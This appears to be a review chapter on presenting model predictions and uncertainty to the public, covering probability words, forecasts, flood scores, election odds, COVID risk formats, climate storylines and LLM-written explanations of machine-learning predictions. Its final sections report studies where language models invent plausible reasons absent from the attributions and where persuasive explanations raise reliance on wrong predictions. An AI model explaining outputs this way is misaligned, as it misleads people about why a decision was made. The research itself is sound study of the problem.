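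### Language models and probability words

A publisher could also ask a language model to choose the words for a short label or a longer explanation. Petridis and colleagues tested whether 19 models assign similar numbers to probability words as people do. They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

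The models put the words in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar but slightly higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models' numbers may have exceeded people's by more for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive words, but the evidence for this was weak.

The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were consistent. They gave it a probability, asked for a word that fitted, and later asked what probability that word meant. A model that always answered 50% would be wrong by an average of 25 points.

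| Average error | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 10 points | GPT-5.5 (4.5), GPT-5 (4.6), GPT-5.4 (5.0), GPT-5.1 (5.2), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6.0), Claude Opus 4.5 (6.6), GPT-4.1 (6.7), GPT-4o (7.1), GPT-5.2 (7.2), Gemma 4 26B (7.6), GPT-OSS-20B (8.3), GPT-5.4 mini (9.0) |
| 10 to 25 points | GPT-4o mini (12.8), Claude Haiku 4.5 (15.0), Gemma 4 8B (20.7) |
| Over 25 points | Qwen 14B (26.3), GPT-5.4 nano (26.8), Mistral 7B (27.0), Llama 3 8B (27.7) |

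Small models did worst, so a publisher that picks one to save money could get labels that mean almost nothing.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models a task closer to the publisher's. Each model received 100 simulated estimates of one risk, such as a catastrophic flood in a region next year. It then chose one of the climate panel's seven terms to describe the likelihood, and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how firm the prediction was.

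The main score, which the researchers call calibration, measures whether a model used stronger words for higher numbers. It is also lower for models that left some of the words unused. It doesn't compare predictions with events. The consistency score measures how often a model used the same word when given the same input again. The best possible score is 1 in every column.

| Model | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, certainty | Consistency, likelihood |
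|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.4 put likelihoods into words almost perfectly. All the models did badly at expressing certainty, mostly choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. The test of certainty was rather harsh, because none of the simulated predictions was completely uncertain. For a risk near 50%, even the least certain prediction had about 95% of its estimates between 36% and 64%, so a model had little reason to use the most extreme phrases. When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score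 rose to 0.57.

Seven of the nine models were small, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models available now. But even a perfect score would only mean that the model follows the panel's scale, which readers often misunderstand. A publisher that wants the panel's words can look them up in a seven-row table instead of using a language model.

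Readers may also ask a chatbot what an official word means. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots about terms used for medical risks. When the chatbots had to give a number, their average answers for "common" were 16.5% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24.5% from Grok 2.0, 38.5% from ChatGPT-4o and 65.5% from Gemini 2.0. All are above the European Commission's upper limit of 10% for the word. When the chatbots could answer freely, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 left out a number in more than 90% of their answers. Anxious wording in a question made the chatbots less likely to give a number.

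### Words, numbers or both

The usual argument for words is that they are easier than numbers. Ho and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural, and that numbers can seem falsely precise. In *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, some family doctors who use software to estimate cancer risk make a similar argument. One says patients "get very hung up on numbers". Other doctors feel that patients have a right to know their own risk.

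A format that is easier for the writer may not be easier for the reader. In the leaflet trials, readers were more satisfied with numbers than with words. In Thaler and colleagues' study, senders also mostly chose numbers when they knew the exact probability and wanted the receiver to guess it. Perhaps people prefer words mainly when they don't know the number, but someone publishing a model's prediction does know it.

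A better objection to numbers is that they can imply false precision, but giving a range can avoid this. If the true annual chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, a homeowner can see how uncertain the estimate is from "between 14% and 45% over thirty years", but not from "unlikely".

The strongest argument for words is that they may help people who struggle with numbers. Büchter and colleagues accept this, and say words may also help anyone facing a page full of figures. This is plausible, especially if people decide by the gist, as fuzzy-trace theory proposes, because someone who can't get the gist from "26%" can get it from a word. But their review couldn't show that less numerate people judge risks better from words, and they called for more research on numeracy. Until someone tests this, a publisher that gives these readers only words may be giving them the least accurate information.

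Policymakers Lab and Budescu recommend giving both words and numbers, but many publishers don't do so consistently. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found that 49 of 198 patient decision aids described risks only in words in at least one section.

The climate experiments show that adding a number to a word helps, but they can't show that adding a word to a number helps, because no group saw only numbers. Büchter and colleagues found one leaflet trial on this question, with 100 participants, in which adding the word seemed to weaken the number's benefits. That is too little evidence to reject using both, but it is a reason to make the number more prominent. The order may matter too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which covers food safety, cites research in which readers' interpretations varied less when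 the number came before the word.

For the house by the river, a notice could read: "26 in 100 houses with this risk will flood at least once in thirty years. A flood is unlikely, but likely enough to plan for." The second sentence gives less numerate readers something to remember, and anyone who disagrees with "unlikely" can use the figure instead. The advice to plan is the publisher's judgement, which depends on how much a flood would cost and how probable it is.

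## Field and survey evidence on public forecasts from models

Most of the experiments described so far used invented vaccines, crimes or products. Weather services, property websites and newsrooms show real model predictions to millions of people, and researchers have studied how some of those people respond. Few of these studies observed real decisions, but they cover more of what can go wrong when the public uses a model's predictions, including errors in the predictions themselves.

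### Weather forecasts and icy roads

Weather forecasters can now calculate probabilities for much of what they predict, but they often publish a single value, such as an overnight low of 34°F. One reason is the widely held belief that the public can't use probabilities. The conference paper *People don’t understand probabilities* compares this belief with the research.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the belief with a computer game. In it, 304 University of Washington students each managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 nights, they saw a predicted low temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 of game money on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. Players earned one real dollar for every $1,000 they finished with above what salting every night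 would have left them.

Salting is worth the money when it costs less than the average penalty it prevents:

chance of frost × $6,000 > $1,000

The player should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 16.7%, but can't work out that chance from a predicted temperature alone, because it also depends on how large the forecast's errors tend to be. Suppose the forecast is 35°F and its errors follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 3 degrees, the chance of frost is 16%, the average penalty for not salting is about $950, and the player should save the salt. If the typical error is 6 degrees, the chance is 31%, the average penalty is about $1,850, and the player should salt. LeClerc built this problem into the game by using the same predicted temperatures twice, with errors twice as large the second time. The average chance of frost was 25% in one set and 36% in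 the other.

Joslyn and LeClerc published the results in 2012. Students who saw the chance of frost as well as the temperature made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, salting roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecasts more. Large forecast errors made students who saw only temperatures reluctant to act, but had less effect on those who saw probabilities.

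Some officials prefer advice to probabilities. LeClerc quotes an American general who told atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." In the experiments, advice on whether to salt the roads did not improve students' decisions when they received it without a probability, and students who received both did best.

False alarms may explain why advice alone didn't help. Good advice in this game is to salt even when the chance of frost is as low as 25%, and on three out of four nights with that chance, the temperature stays above freezing. A student who knows the probability expects this, but one who sees only the advice may conclude that the adviser is often wrong. Real warnings have the same problem. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents did not obey mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death", although many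 things besides the wording affect whether people leave.

Advice without a probability is also the same for everyone, even though some people lose more than others by following it. A household that can move its car uphill in five minutes should do so at a much lower chance of flooding than would justify closing a shop for the day. If the river alarm includes the 14% chance of a flood, the household and the shop owner can each choose sensibly.

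The game was easier than most real decisions. Players knew the exact cost and penalty and learned the outcome every night, whereas a homeowner may wait decades to learn anything from a flood notice. The students were also young, with an average age of 19.5. However, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits of numerical probabilities don't depend on higher education. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) found that more numerate people made better decisions with probabilities, but that probabilities didn't make any group's decisions substantially worse.

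*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how probabilities affect people's protective decisions. It concludes that average people can use probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if the forecaster presents them well. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, by Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, reports that the US National Weather Service is now asking its regional offices to use more probabilities. The paper recommends that graphics of probabilities also describe the likely impacts.

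### Flood scores on property listings

Between October 2020 and January 2021, the American property website Redfin randomly chose which of 17.5 million users would see First Street's flood scores on its listings. The scores run from 1 to 10 and combine the chance of flooding over thirty years with its likely depth. Daryl Fairweather, Redfin's chief economist, and three colleagues describe the experiment in *Expecting Climate Change* (2024).

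The scores affected which homes people viewed, bid on and bought. The change was clearest among users who had been looking at homes with severe or extreme risk, which had an average score of 8.5. Those who could see the scores went on to bid on homes with an average score of 3.9, while those who couldn't see them bid on homes that still averaged 8.5.

This is strong evidence that a number can change a costly decision without a story. It helped that buyers saw the score while they were choosing and could find a safer house on the same website. Someone who already owns the house by the river can't switch houses so easily. Redfin compared the score only with no score, so the experiment can't show whether Ruth Dolan's story or a plain "26% over thirty years" would have had more effect than the score. It also doesn't show what buyers thought the scores meant.

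Zillow, a larger property website, added First Street's scores in 2024 but removed them from its listings in November 2025, leaving a link to First Street's own site. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales. A Californian listing service also questioned their accuracy, including predictions of flooding in places that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. Redfin kept the scores.

How strongly a long dry record counts against a flood prediction depends on the predicted probability. A house with a 1% annual chance of flooding has a 60% chance of staying dry for fifty years (0.99^50), so fifty dry years are very weak evidence against that estimate. If the estimate is 10% a year, the chance of fifty dry years is only about 0.5%, and the owner has good reason to object. A score from 1 to 10 is hard to check this way because it doesn't give the probability.

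A website could answer sellers' complaints better by publishing how often the model's past predictions came true across thousands of houses, and by letting owners correct errors such as the wrong ground height. Replacing the score with a link does neither, and makes buyers look for the information themselves.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Election forecasters often publish a candidate's chance of winning, which readers can confuse with the candidate's expected share of the vote. Suppose a model predicts that a candidate will get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a typical error of 2 points. The candidate loses if the result is more than 2 points below the prediction, which happens about 16% of the time, so the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a vote share will expect a landslide in a close race. If the typical error is 4 points, the same predicted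 vote share gives only a 69% chance of winning.

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes ran a survey experiment with more than 4,000 American adults. Participants read a forecast of an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a chance of winning or both. Some participants confused the vote share with the chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning were also more certain that the leading candidate would win.

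In a second experiment, participants played an election game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. They voted less often when one side had a much better chance of winning, while predicted vote shares had no such effect. Westwood and colleagues worry that published forecasts could also lower turnout in real elections.

Lower turnout in the game isn't necessarily a mistake, since it makes little sense to pay for a vote that will almost certainly change nothing. But players who treat 84% as certainty are wrong, because a candidate with that chance loses about one race in six. The game also leaves out duty, habit and the other stakes of a real election. The survey gives clearer evidence of misunderstanding. A newsroom can make that misunderstanding less likely by printing both figures with a sentence such as "a normal polling error would be enough to change the winner".

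### What newsrooms leave out

Journalists often know how uncertain a prediction is and decide not to show it. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop held in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven German-speaking newsrooms. Before the workshop, the researchers reviewed about 900 online articles from 17 outlets and found 75 graphics that explicitly showed uncertainty.

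The journalists gave several practical reasons for leaving out uncertainty. Many datasets come without a margin of error. Calculating, drawing and explaining one takes time, so journalists are more likely to do it for a long project than for the daily news. On a phone, the shaded bands around six or seven parties' polling lines overlap so much that readers can't tell the lines apart. Some journalists also feared readers would give up, or would take uncertainty as a sign that the newsroom didn't know what it was doing.

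Sometimes the reason was editorial. One team chose not to draw attention to overlapping ranges because it wanted to show that the conservative Union parties were ahead of the far-right AfD. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poll of 1,000 people puts one party at 27% and another at 25%. The typical sampling error in the gap between them is:

√((0.27 + 0.25 − 0.02²) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

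The 2-point lead is smaller than the typical error in that lead, though the first party is still more likely than not to be ahead. "Probably ahead" would be an accurate headline, but this poll alone doesn't justify "ahead", although an average of several polls might.

Journalists also leave out precise figures to prevent misunderstanding. One newsroom mapped reported fighting in a war as shaded areas, because readers might have mistaken individual points for a complete record of the battles. Hurricane forecasters traditionally draw a cone to show where the storm's centre is likely to go, but readers tend to misunderstand it. One journalist suggested drawing the paths from 1,000 simulations instead. Like the simulated mortgages described earlier, these would show many possible outcomes rather than one.

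The journalists liked "scrollytelling", in which a graphic changes step by step as the reader scrolls through an explanation. But they had little evidence about what readers understood. They relied mostly on clicks, comments and how many people reached the end, which measure interest rather than understanding. Eleven journalists can't represent the whole profession, and Garro and colleagues invited people with experience of showing uncertainty, so other newsrooms may well show it less.

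### Personal COVID-19 risks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers began building calculators that estimated a person's risk of dying if infected. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested ways to present the results. In June and July 2020 they interviewed members of the public and family doctors, and surveyed 5,520 people in the UK. Participants knew that the results they saw were hypothetical and not their own.

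In one experiment, people rated risks from 0.1% to 20% on a line from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100. For risks of 1% or more, people rated counts out of 100 about 10 points higher than the equivalent percentages, and counts out of 1,000 about 13 points higher. They rated "1 in" figures about 30 points higher.

Wording alone can't explain all of these gaps, because people also judge a risk by comparing it with other numbers they have just seen. Two of the groups saw the 1% risk in the same words, "1 in 100", but rated it very differently because they had seen the other risks in different formats. Among people who saw the 1% risk first, the two groups gave similar ratings. A publisher that prints only one number therefore doesn't control which numbers readers compare it with.

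In interviews, half of the people asked to quantify the risks started by describing types of people instead, such as the old or those in good health. The researchers therefore tested whether "personas", or descriptions of individuals, could give the numbers context. Unlike an anecdote, a persona describes a person but no events. One was "a white man aged 30 with no underlying health conditions".

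Some of the 700 people in this experiment saw descriptions that didn't fit the numbers. They rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for the healthy 30-year-old man, so the descriptions affected their ratings more than a 200-fold difference in the stated risk.

This looks like base-rate neglect, but the participants had some justification. They knew that age greatly increases the risk of dying from COVID-19, and a calculator that gives a healthy young man a 20% risk is probably broken. A description can help readers notice such a mistake, but it does harm when the surprising number is right, for instance when a house on a hill is likely to flood because a drain is too small. The experiment can't distinguish sensible doubt from base-rate neglect, because it included no question about whether participants believed the numbers.

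Other kinds of context confused people. Some interviewees who read that 75% of people had a higher risk than they did thought their own risk was 75%. People make a similar mistake when they read a candidate's chance of winning as a share of the vote. In both cases, they don't know what the percentage measures. Most interviewees found a comparison with seasonal flu helpful, but most of those asked about a comparison with accidental injuries found it irrelevant.

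The researchers also asked about logarithmic scales, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by the same amount. These scales fit tiny and large risks on one line, but 21 of 29 interviewees found them confusing or unfair. In the survey experiment, people gave a linear scale an average trust rating of 4.22 out of 7 and a logarithmic one 4.01. This difference could be due to chance according to Freeman and colleagues' own test, although they later describe the linear scale as significantly more trusted.

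In the final experiment, 2,500 people each saw one of five realistic designs. The designs varied in whether they had a visual scale, what they compared the risk with, and whether they gave the chance of death or survival. The planned comparisons showed no reliable differences between designs, although people preferred the designs with a scale.

The size of the risk affected how much people expected to worry. People who imagined a 20% chance of dying said they would worry more about activities such as shopping in a busy supermarket, and their average rating rose from 4.71 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. Those who imagined a 0.01% chance said they would worry less, and their average fell from 4.78 to 4.52. The changes were modest but in the right direction, even though the numbers were unfamiliar and the disease was frightening.

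Freeman and colleagues recommend giving the percentage first, adding a count out of 10,000, and placing both on a linear scale alongside descriptions of several people and their risks. A flood notice could similarly show the 26% for the house by the river between the figures for a house on higher ground and one at the water's edge, to give the homeowner a relevant comparison.

### A Thanksgiving dinner for ten

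A comparison can help people judge how large a risk is, but it doesn't explain where the number comes from. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested whether people respond better when a graphic explains this step by step. Their first study, run the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, concerned the chance that at least one person at a dinner for ten has COVID-19 when 4% of the community is infected. They put that chance at 40%.

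Participants saw a bar chart of the 40% risk, the same chart with part of an anecdote, a longer anecdote about someone who caught the disease at a family dinner, or a narrative visualisation. The visualisation led up to the same bar chart over seven pages, using rows of small figures to show how the risk builds up. The researchers analysed the answers of 532 people who planned to eat with others from outside their home.

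After people saw the chart alone, their concern about infection fell by almost 5 points on a 100-point scale, although they now estimated the risk to be higher. Concern was 5.5 points higher after the narrative visualisation than after the chart, and 8.3 points higher after the anecdote. Because the researchers ran 20 tests, they set a strict standard for a reliable difference, and only the anecdote met it.

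About four weeks later, 407 of these participants answered a second survey. None of the formats had a detectable effect on how many people had changed their Thanksgiving plans, on their plans for the December holidays, or on how concerned they still were.

The second study, in early 2022, used an imaginary disease and a visualisation only three pages long. It replaced the bar chart with a pictograph and added the 40% figure to the long anecdote. Among the 1,436 people who passed the attention checks, concern didn't differ reliably between the formats, and the chart no longer reduced it. But on 100-point scales, people who saw the narrative visualisation rated their trust in the data 8.8 points higher and their own understanding 12.4 points higher than those who saw the static chart.

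Fansher and colleagues argue that the visualisation raises concern indirectly, by making people feel that they understand the data and therefore trust it. They estimate this indirect effect at less than one point out of 100. Their finding that a short explanation can increase trust without a frightening story is more useful, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each format or test whether they had understood the calculation.

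The calculation itself seems to be wrong. The 40% appears to be ten times 4%, which is the same mistake as adding up thirty annual flood risks. If the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is infected is:

1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.335, or 33.5%

The chance that at least one dinner guest is infected would be 40% only if two infected people never came to the same dinner. Family members often infect each other, so infected guests are more likely to come together, and the chance is below the 33.5% expected if infections were independent. A step-by-step explanation therefore increased people's trust in a figure that was too high. Readers who see the steps may check the arithmetic, but they may also accept it because it looks thorough. A publisher that explains a prediction this way should have someone else check every step first.

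### Climate storylines

Fansher and colleagues used a narrative to explain a probability. Shepherd and colleagues deliberately omit probabilities from their storylines, which describe only what would happen if one physically consistent course of events occurred.

A researcher can build a storyline by finding out what caused a real flood, then simulating the same winds and pressure patterns in a warmer climate. The researcher then uses the simulated rain to work out how high the river would rise. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so a storm like the one that threatens the house by the river might bring about 14% more rain if the air were 2 degrees warmer. But a warmer winter may also leave less snow to melt. The simulation can show which effect is larger for that storm.

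Storylines can also cover changes in the winds, which climate models predict less consistently than warming. For Europe, Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd (2017) constructed several storylines instead of averaging the models' predictions. The storylines differed in how much the air high above the tropics warmed and in how the winter winds around the Arctic changed. Someone planning a reservoir can check whether it would cope with each storyline.

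The main objection is that a storyline hides how likely its events are. For floods that come from one type of storm:

chance of a flood = chance of the storm × chance of a flood if the storm comes

A storyline that keeps the storm fixed can show only how likely that storm is to flood the house, not how often the storm comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the storm now comes in 5% of years and floods the house 20% of the time, so the annual chance of a flood is 1%. In a warmer climate, the storm floods the house 30% of the time but comes in only 3% of years, so the annual chance falls to 0.9%. The storyline would correctly show a more dangerous storm, but a homeowner who read nothing else would wrongly conclude that floods were becoming more common.

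Shepherd and colleagues answer that for many places there is no trustworthy estimate of how often the storm will come. Climate models give conflicting predictions of how winds will change, and the share of models that predict an outcome isn't its probability. A single percentage would mix the well-understood effect of warmer air with a guess about the winds. The storyline keeps the two separate, and a researcher can add a probability later if one becomes available.

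This is a good answer for someone who wants to find weak points. New York's transit staff could plan which signals to remove before a surge without knowing whether such surges come once in fifty years or once in two hundred. It is less convincing for someone setting an insurance premium or choosing between a flood wall and a new hospital, because those decisions depend on how often the damage happens. Even a rough range for that frequency would help them.

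There is little evidence on how well people understand storylines. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) notes that researchers don't often systematically test new ways of communicating climate uncertainty. The existing tests suggest combining explanations with numbers. *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause et al., 2021) reviews studies in which people understood uncertain findings better when they read why the findings were uncertain, and when ranges had numerical upper and lower limits.

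### Wrong numbers and missing context

Some of these failures came from the numbers themselves. The dinner estimate was too high, and some flood scores may be wrong for particular houses. Adding a story doesn't correct a wrong number, and an explanation may make people trust that number more. People can also misjudge a risk because of its format even when the number is right, as when they judge "1 in 100" to be riskier than 1%.

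Missing context explains more of the failures. The road managers needed to know how far the temperature might be from the forecast. Election readers needed to know that 84% was a chance of winning, not a share of the vote, and people with a COVID-19 score needed other people's scores to compare it with. A publisher can supply this context with another number or a one-sentence definition, without telling a story.

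The bar chart of the dinner risk is the best case for adding a narrative, because people trusted the figure more when they could see where it came from. But there is only weak evidence that the narrative also made them more concerned, and nobody measured whether they understood the risk better. Storylines are useful instead when the missing context is a chain of events that no one has thought to prepare for. A homeowner might need one to see that the road will flood before the house does, which the 26% doesn't show.

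## Tests of machine-learning predictions explained in prose

The dinner visualisation could show every step because the calculation used only two numbers. A machine-learning model that estimates whether someone will repay a loan may use twenty, and combine them in ways that even its developers can't easily follow. Lenders still have to explain refusals to applicants. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" when a decision rests on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*). Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models to write such explanations as stories.

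### How feature attribution works

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default, and that its average prediction for all applicants is 20%. A feature attribution divides the difference of 10 percentage points among the applicant's details:

20% + 8 (missed payments) + 5 (low income) − 3 (long employment) = 30%

The most widely used method, SHAP, always produces contributions that add up in this way. The effect of one input can depend on the others, so SHAP averages it over every possible order in which the inputs can be added. Suppose the prediction averages 26% when the calculation uses only the missed payments, 23% when it uses only the low income, and 33% when it uses both. The missed payments add 6 points if they come before the income (from 20% to 26%) and 10 if they come after it (from 23% to 33%), so their contribution is 8. Low income adds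 3 points or 7, so its contribution is 5. Long employment lowers the prediction by 3 points in every order.

These contributions describe the model's output, not causes in the world. Perhaps the applicant missed payments because of an illness that will also make the new loan hard to repay. If so, paying off the old debts wouldn't remove the risk.

If the calculation leaves out the missed payments and keeps the other two inputs, the prediction falls from 30% to 20%, a drop of 10 points rather than the 8 attributed to them. A record with no missed payments might lower it further. Readers also can't tell from the contributions whether 30% was a good estimate, because the contributions in a feature attribution add up even when the model is badly calibrated.

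### From a list to a narrative

As a list, the explanation for this applicant could look like this:

- Average risk of default: 20%
- Missed payments: +8 points
- Low income: +5 points
- Long employment: −3 points
- This applicant's risk: 30%

A program can turn the list into sentences by filling in a template:

> The model predicts a 30% risk of default, compared with an average of 20%. Missed payments had the largest effect, raising the prediction by 8 percentage points. Low income raised it by 5 points, and long employment lowered it by 3.

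A language model might write something more like this:

> An average applicant has a 20% risk of default. This applicant has missed payments before, which suggests trouble keeping up with debts, and has a low income, which leaves little to spare for a new loan. Both raise the risk. Years in the same job lower it, but by less, so the model predicts a 30% risk.

The last version is the most pleasant to read and the only one that gives reasons. Those reasons are plausible, but the writer added them. The attribution contains nothing about trouble with debts or money to spare.

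Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, proposed using language models to explain predictions as stories. They argued that SHAP charts are too technical for most people and list too many inputs. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the model's prediction, and a table showing the person's details and how much each contributed to the prediction. They then asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made the prediction.

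Not everything a language model writes from such a table is a narrative. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call the template version a description, and propose seven automatic measures of how narrative an explanation is. Several of them use perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. One measure shuffles the sentences and calculates:

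(perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) ÷ perplexity in order

On a measure of how much sentence order matters, an example narrative scored 0.52 and a description of the same prediction scored 0.40. Another measure gives higher scores to text with phrases such as "as a result", so a writer could raise the score by adding them even where one event did not cause another.

Cedro and Martens also wrote a meaningless paragraph, with sentences such as "Feature X is important, feature Y is less important", to show that older measures of word variety don't distinguish it from a real explanation. Their own measures may have the same problem. One of them, the squared variety of word pairs divided by the logarithm of perplexity, is 0.31 for both the meaningless paragraph and the real narrative, according to their figures. They didn't test any of the measures on readers, so a high score shows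 that a text resembles a story, but not that people understand it better.

### Readers' ratings and a comprehension test

In one survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 members of the public found the narratives convincing in 93% of cases, and easy to interpret about as often. A group of 36 data scientists found them convincing in 78% of cases. Five experts objected that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

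To test comprehension, another survey had 68 people imagine working at a bank and answer four questions, once with a story about one applicant and once with a SHAP chart for another.

| Question | Correct with the story | Correct with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
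| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you lend to this person? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The difference on the third question could be due to chance. The large difference on the first is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. People with the story could pick the option that matched its summary, while people with the chart had to work out the right option from the contributions. The second question is better evidence, since people had to apply the explanation to a new case.

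However, no participants saw the template version. The study compared prose with a technical chart, so the benefit may come from using words at all, as it may have when people predicted marathon times. The last question had no right answer, because the model could be wrong about the applicant, but the responses suggest that understanding the model better didn't make people more inclined to agree with it.

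Changing a model's inputs can also make its explanations clearer. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about signs of smoking. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative inputs and another on five that were both informative and easy to understand. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight in place of two blood-test results. They used a template, not a language model, to turn the SHAP contributions into text.

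When 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the two kinds scored about the same. On a scale from 10 to 50, explanations with understandable inputs scored 1.03 points higher for the phone company and 0.08 higher for smoking, and either difference could be chance. Another 60 people compared the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability that they chose the one with understandable inputs was 64.5% for the phone company and 71.5% for smoking. Neither test measured whether people understood more, and a reader may be familiar with "age" without knowing why it helps predict smoking.

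One clear advantage of the approach over a rewritten story is that the simpler explanation is still true of the model that made the prediction. Rossberg and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, but only compared with the other five-input model. On the smoking data, both five-input models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for smokers and for non-smokers) of about 76%, while models with all 24 inputs averaged 83%. Limiting the model to five inputs to keep the explanation short therefore reduced accuracy.

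### Scores from language models

Surveys are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask language models to mark the explanations instead. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *From XAI to Stories* with 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the explanation, the style of the instructions and the attributions. Some explanations used SHAP, some used a similar method called LIME, and some had no attributions, only the forecast, its inputs and the forecasting model's record.

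GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on four scales: accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. Explanations written with either kind of attribution averaged 4.28, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. The choice of model to write the explanations mattered far more, with averages of 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for the small Llama 3 8B. The choice of model accounted for 50% of the variation in scores for relevance to experts, and the attributions accounted for 2%.

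DeepSeek-R1 scored some explanations that it had generated, although averaging its scores with GPT-4's should have reduced any bias towards them. The explanations covered only three weeks of one household's electricity use, so the ranking of language models may not hold elsewhere.

The small effect of attributions is the more worrying result. The accuracy scale was meant to measure how faithful explanations were to the attributions, but explanations written without attributions scored 4.49, almost the same as the 4.53 for those written with SHAP. A language model can apparently write a convincing explanation of a forecast without information on how much each input contributed to it, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation is true.

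*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether highly rated explanations help with a task. Language models again took the place of readers, making 2,730 judgements across five tasks. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any task. They raised the models' confidence, but text without useful content had a similar effect. When the researchers corrupted the inputs to the forecast, an explanation seemed to make the models less likely to detect that the forecast was unreliable.

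These results are weak evidence about people. In one task, the language models had to judge whether a forecast was wrong by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30% or by more. They were right 42% of the time with the attributions and the forecasting model's record, and 39% when they also had the explanation. Always answering "5% to 15%" would have been right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, or 48%, so the models did badly with or without the explanation. The explanations are also meant for people who can't read a table of contributions without help, as a language model can.

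Researchers are checking when models can replace people. In one comparison in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), the models did so well on a text task without help that an explanation could improve their answers only slightly.

### Whether people decide better

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, deciding either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw details about the person in question and a prediction from GPT-4o, and learned the right answer after each case. A quarter of the participants got no explanation with the prediction. The others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

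The explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy, but they made people follow GPT-4o's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Exploratory results suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

People can rely on a model more without becoming noticeably more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a narrative makes people follow an extra 10% of its predictions, right or wrong. They gain 7 correct answers and lose 3, so their accuracy rises by 4 points. If the model were right half the time, they would gain nothing. To improve decisions by more than this, an explanation has to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

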